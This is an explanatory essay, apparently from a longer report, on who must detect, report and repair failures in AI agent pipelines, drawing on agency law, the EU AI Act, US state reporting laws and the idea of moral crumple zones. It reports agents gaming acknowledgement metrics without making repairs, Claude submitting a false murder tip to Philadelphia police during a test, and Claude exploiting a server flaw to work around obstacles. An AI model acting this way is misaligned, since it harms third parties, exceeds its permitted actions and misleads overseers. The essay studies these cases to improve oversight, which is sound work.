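The results also depend on what counts as one failure. The monitor found the first duplicate after 60 minutes, but the second backup didn't find the other 39 until 11:08. If each customer counts separately, the average time to discovery is about 68 minutes. A company should choose one way of counting and keep to it, especially if the law requires it to report an incident within a set time after discovery.

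An average discovery time can hide the worst failures, which are the ones the monitor never finds. Suppose a company plants 20 duplicates in a drill, and the monitor finds 12 of them after an average of ten minutes but never finds the other eight. A report of "ten minutes to discovery" would be accurate but would leave out the 40% that the monitor missed. The company can report both figures because it knows how many duplicates it planted, whereas in normal operation it can count only the failures that somebody eventually found.

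Agents and their developers may also learn to improve a metric without improving the repair. For example, an agent can acknowledge every case within a second and then do nothing. The company should therefore publish the time to acknowledgement only alongside the time to repair, and take the repair time from the payment service's records rather than the agent's own report.

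## When does the duty fall on people and companies?

In the worked example, a person in the accounts team accepted the three cases in which a customer had already spent the extra £25. No agent could have settled those cases, however good its tools, because whether each customer owes the £25 is a legal question between that customer and the company. English law generally lets a company recover money it paid by mistake, but a customer who spent it in good faith may have a defence, called change of position, if repayment would be unfair. Spending the money on groceries they would have bought anyway usually isn't enough for that defence.

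### What an agent can pay but cannot owe

An agent with access to a bank account can send compensation, pay a fine or carry out a court order, but the legal obligation falls on a person or company, because an agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it. An agent can also gather logs for a regulator and draft the answers, but the regulator needs a person or company it can penalise if those answers are false.

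In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt. The chatbot had told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. As the tribunal understood the defence, Air Canada was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

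A legislature could make AI agents legal persons, as it has done with companies. The European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots in 2017, but by 2020 it opposed legal personality for AI. One objection is that a company could give its refund agent only £100 to cover claims from 40 customers. Requiring insurance would help, but a person or company would still have to pay the premiums.

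### The payroll firm and its bookkeeper

The closest legal rule for a delegation chain is in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law by the American Law Institute. It isn't binding, but courts often follow it. In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control.

Suppose a company hires a payroll firm, which has permission to appoint its own bookkeeper. The bookkeeper carelessly pays 40 employees twice. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, the bookkeeper is a subagent.

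1. The payroll firm answers to the company for the bookkeeper's conduct, even if it chose the bookkeeper with care.
2. The bookkeeper owes duties to both the payroll firm and the company.
3. The bookkeeper can bind the company in dealings with outsiders, within the authority that the company allowed.

The first consequence resembles task-based responsibility in the logic of Royakkers and colleagues, where an agent that delegates a task remains responsible for it.

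However, if the payroll firm only recommends the bookkeeper and the company does the hiring, the two are coagents, and the payroll firm doesn't automatically answer for the bookkeeper's mistakes. A manager and the staff below her are normally coagents too, because they all work for the same employer. An orchestrator and five subagents that one company runs look more like a manager and her staff than like a payroll firm and a bookkeeper it hired. So even if the law treated them as people, the subagency rule probably wouldn't make the orchestrator answer for the double refunds.

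### Where the comparison with software fails

The law doesn't treat AI agents as people. A legal agent must be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and obligations, and must consent to the role. A comment in the Restatement classes computer programs as instrumentalities, or tools, of whoever uses them. On this view, the refund pipeline involves no legal delegation, because the company that paid 40 people twice was using a complicated tool.

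This makes it easy to identify who is responsible for the money, but not when the company knew about the error. When a human employee learns something important to their job, the law usually treats the employer as knowing it too. The timing is less clear if a monitor finds a duplicate at 11:00 and no person reads the alert until Monday. Many legal duties begin with knowledge, so the timing can determine whether the company acted soon enough.

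The subagency rule is more useful when the chain spans more than one firm. Suppose the company buys its orchestrator from one vendor, and the orchestrator sends the payments through a second vendor's agent. Both vendors are legal persons, so the first could be the company's agent and the second a subagent. But selling software doesn't usually make the seller the buyer's agent, so much depends on whether the first vendor agreed to act on the company's behalf or only to supply a tool.

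In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that the Workday software employers used to screen applicants was discriminatory. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting candidates to it. This early ruling didn't find Workday liable, but it shows that a vendor can take on an agent's legal duties when its software does work that the customer's own staff once did.

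Legal scholars have so far written more about who is responsible for an agent than about who must act in the first hour after it fails. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, may not work on AI agents that decide quickly and for reasons nobody can interpret. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose objective standards of conduct, so a court needn't ask what a program intended. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl observe that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to third parties who deal with an agent, a group that includes the 40 customers.

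Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet (2025) deal more directly with cases involving several firms in *Ahead of the Curve*, an analysis of AI agents under EU law. They propose that the model's developer build the basic safeguards, the firm that builds a system on the model adapt them, and the firm that uses the system apply them. This division is sensible for preventing failures, but after a failure each firm can plausibly say that the fault lay in another firm's part of the work.

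One legal answer to that problem is joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full loss from any responsible firm. The firms then divide the cost among themselves, much as liability can pass back along a delegation contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes this approach to defective products, including software, that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help with a wrongly reversed refund.

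### Who must correct a system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns some repairs directly. Under Article 20, for example, the provider of a non-compliant high-risk system must act immediately to correct or withdraw it. The provider is roughly the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must also inform the system's distributors and, where applicable, the firms using it.

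The duty begins when the provider considers, or has reason to consider, that the system doesn't comply. As Lawniczak points out, this depends on the provider's belief, not on whether the system actually breaks the rules. The provider therefore can't wait for proof before acting. The words "have reason to consider" may also cover a provider whose logs contain clear evidence that no employee has read, although a court would have to decide how far the words extend.

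Article 25 determines who counts as the provider when several firms are involved. A firm takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a vendor sells a general-purpose office agent, and a bank adapts it to decide which customers are creditworthy. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the bank becomes the provider and must make any corrections that Article 20 requires. It may need the vendor's help, since it can't see inside the product. The Act requires the vendor to supply the necessary information, technical access and help, unless the vendor clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk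 system. A provider must also agree in writing on such help with the firms that supply its components, with an exception for many free and open-source tools.

This is close to what a handoff between agents needs. The Act names one firm to make the repair and requires others to give it what it needs to do so. As with Article 36(4), the legislature chose the responsible party before anything went wrong.

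The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Sending refunds is probably not a high-risk use anyway, so the company in the example would have to rely on its contracts and on ordinary law.

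### Fifteen days in California, 72 hours in New York

California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to report certain failures. Neither law makes anyone undo the harm.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
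| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| When the time starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer learns of the incident |

The laws cover few of the failures that pipelines are likely to produce. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Forty double refunds are far less serious than either. The laws also put the duty to report on the model's developer, which may not know about a failure in another company's pipeline unless that company tells it.

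Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the failure. This is fair to a developer that looks hard for failures and reports them quickly, but it puts no pressure on one that rarely looks. A 2026 case shows how much the starting point can matter.

### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the page did not describe a perpetrator.

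Claude's instructions told it not to log in, open accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or make destructive submissions. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A person would probably see that a false witness statement is destructive, but a list of forbidden actions works poorly when the agent doesn't recognise that an action is covered.

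The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives most of the following timeline, based on the police's account.

| Date | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip, and the website flags it as spam | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers the tip | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 8 | Anthropic and the police meet | 82 |
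| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the submission in the website's records only after Anthropic told them where to look. The tip had gone to spam, for reasons officials haven't explained, and never reached investigators. If it had, detectives could have spent up to 81 days on a witness who didn't exist.

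The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days and reporting took nine. In its report, Anthropic dates the notice to October 8, a day later than the police do, and says it shared the finding as soon as it had completed its technical review. The review may explain the nine days, but it doesn't fully justify them, because the police needed only the date and text of the tip to find and disregard it, and Anthropic could have sent those before it understood the cause.

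The incident falls outside both state laws because nobody was hurt and there was no prospect of a catastrophe. If similar deadlines had applied, reporting after nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one. Neither deadline would have affected the first 72 days, when the evidence was in Anthropic's logs. A duty to check the logs within, say, a day of any test that touches real websites would have helped the police far more than a shorter reporting deadline.

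Anthropic stopped the test process that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems and has built tools that blocked every case in its report when the company tried them. Anthropic is also changing its training, but accepts that training alone isn't yet enough.

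Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other kinds of incident, including one in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", where Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the false tip well, since Claude faced no obstacle. Anthropic thinks Claude was probably just producing example content for the task. If so, tools that look for agents evading restrictions could miss the next false tip, which makes the new validation step more important.

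No other agent took over the repair here, and probably none could have taken over all of it. An agent reading the logs might have spotted the tip in July and raised an alarm. But the police needed to hear from someone who could speak for Anthropic, answer their questions and commit the company to changes. They also depended entirely on Anthropic to come forward. According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

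### The moral crumple zone

Some duties must end with a person, but a company that puts a person at the end of every chain may not have solved the problem. It may have created what Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) calls a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

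One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Early reports put much of the blame on the operators. A person in accounts who sees "duplicates reclaimed" on a screen is in a similar position if the message means only that an agent sent the requests.

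A more recent case is less clear-cut. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

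Vasquez had some control, because an attentive driver might have braked in time. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and Uber had designed a job that consisted mostly of such watching. A company makes the same mistake, with lower stakes, when it asks someone to approve hundreds of correct refunds a day and relies on them to catch a wrong one.

The EU AI Act has a partial remedy for high-risk systems. Providers must design them so that a person can override or stop them and understand their limits. The firms that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

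| What the person needs | For the 40 reversals | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | The payment service's records beside the amounts owed | They approve an agent's description of the problem |
| A manageable question | Code confirms the routine cases and flags the odd ones | They have to check 40 customers in seven minutes, or 10.5 seconds each |
| Real power to refuse | They can reject any reversal, and the batch stays paused meanwhile | The reversals go ahead if they don't answer |
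| Someone to ask | A colleague who knows the payment system, and a deputy when they are away | They guess, or nobody answers |
| Practice | Occasional drills that include a wrong reversal | The first real error is also the first they have seen |
| A record of what they saw | The log keeps the screen they approved, with the time | An auditor judges them by facts that came out later |

If the company can't provide these, it shouldn't describe the person as the safeguard. Either way, the employer will usually have to compensate the customers, because the law makes employers liable for mistakes employees make in the course of their work. The employee can still lose their job or, as in Tempe, face prosecution.

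Naumov and Tao's stricter definition of responsibility, which requires an agent to have known how to prevent the outcome, gives an auditor a reasonable test. If the person in accounts received a list with one wrong reversal clearly flagged and approved the list anyway, they meet that definition. If the request read only "approve 40 repairs", they could have prevented the error by refusing, but had no way to know that they should. The people who designed the request should then answer for the error.
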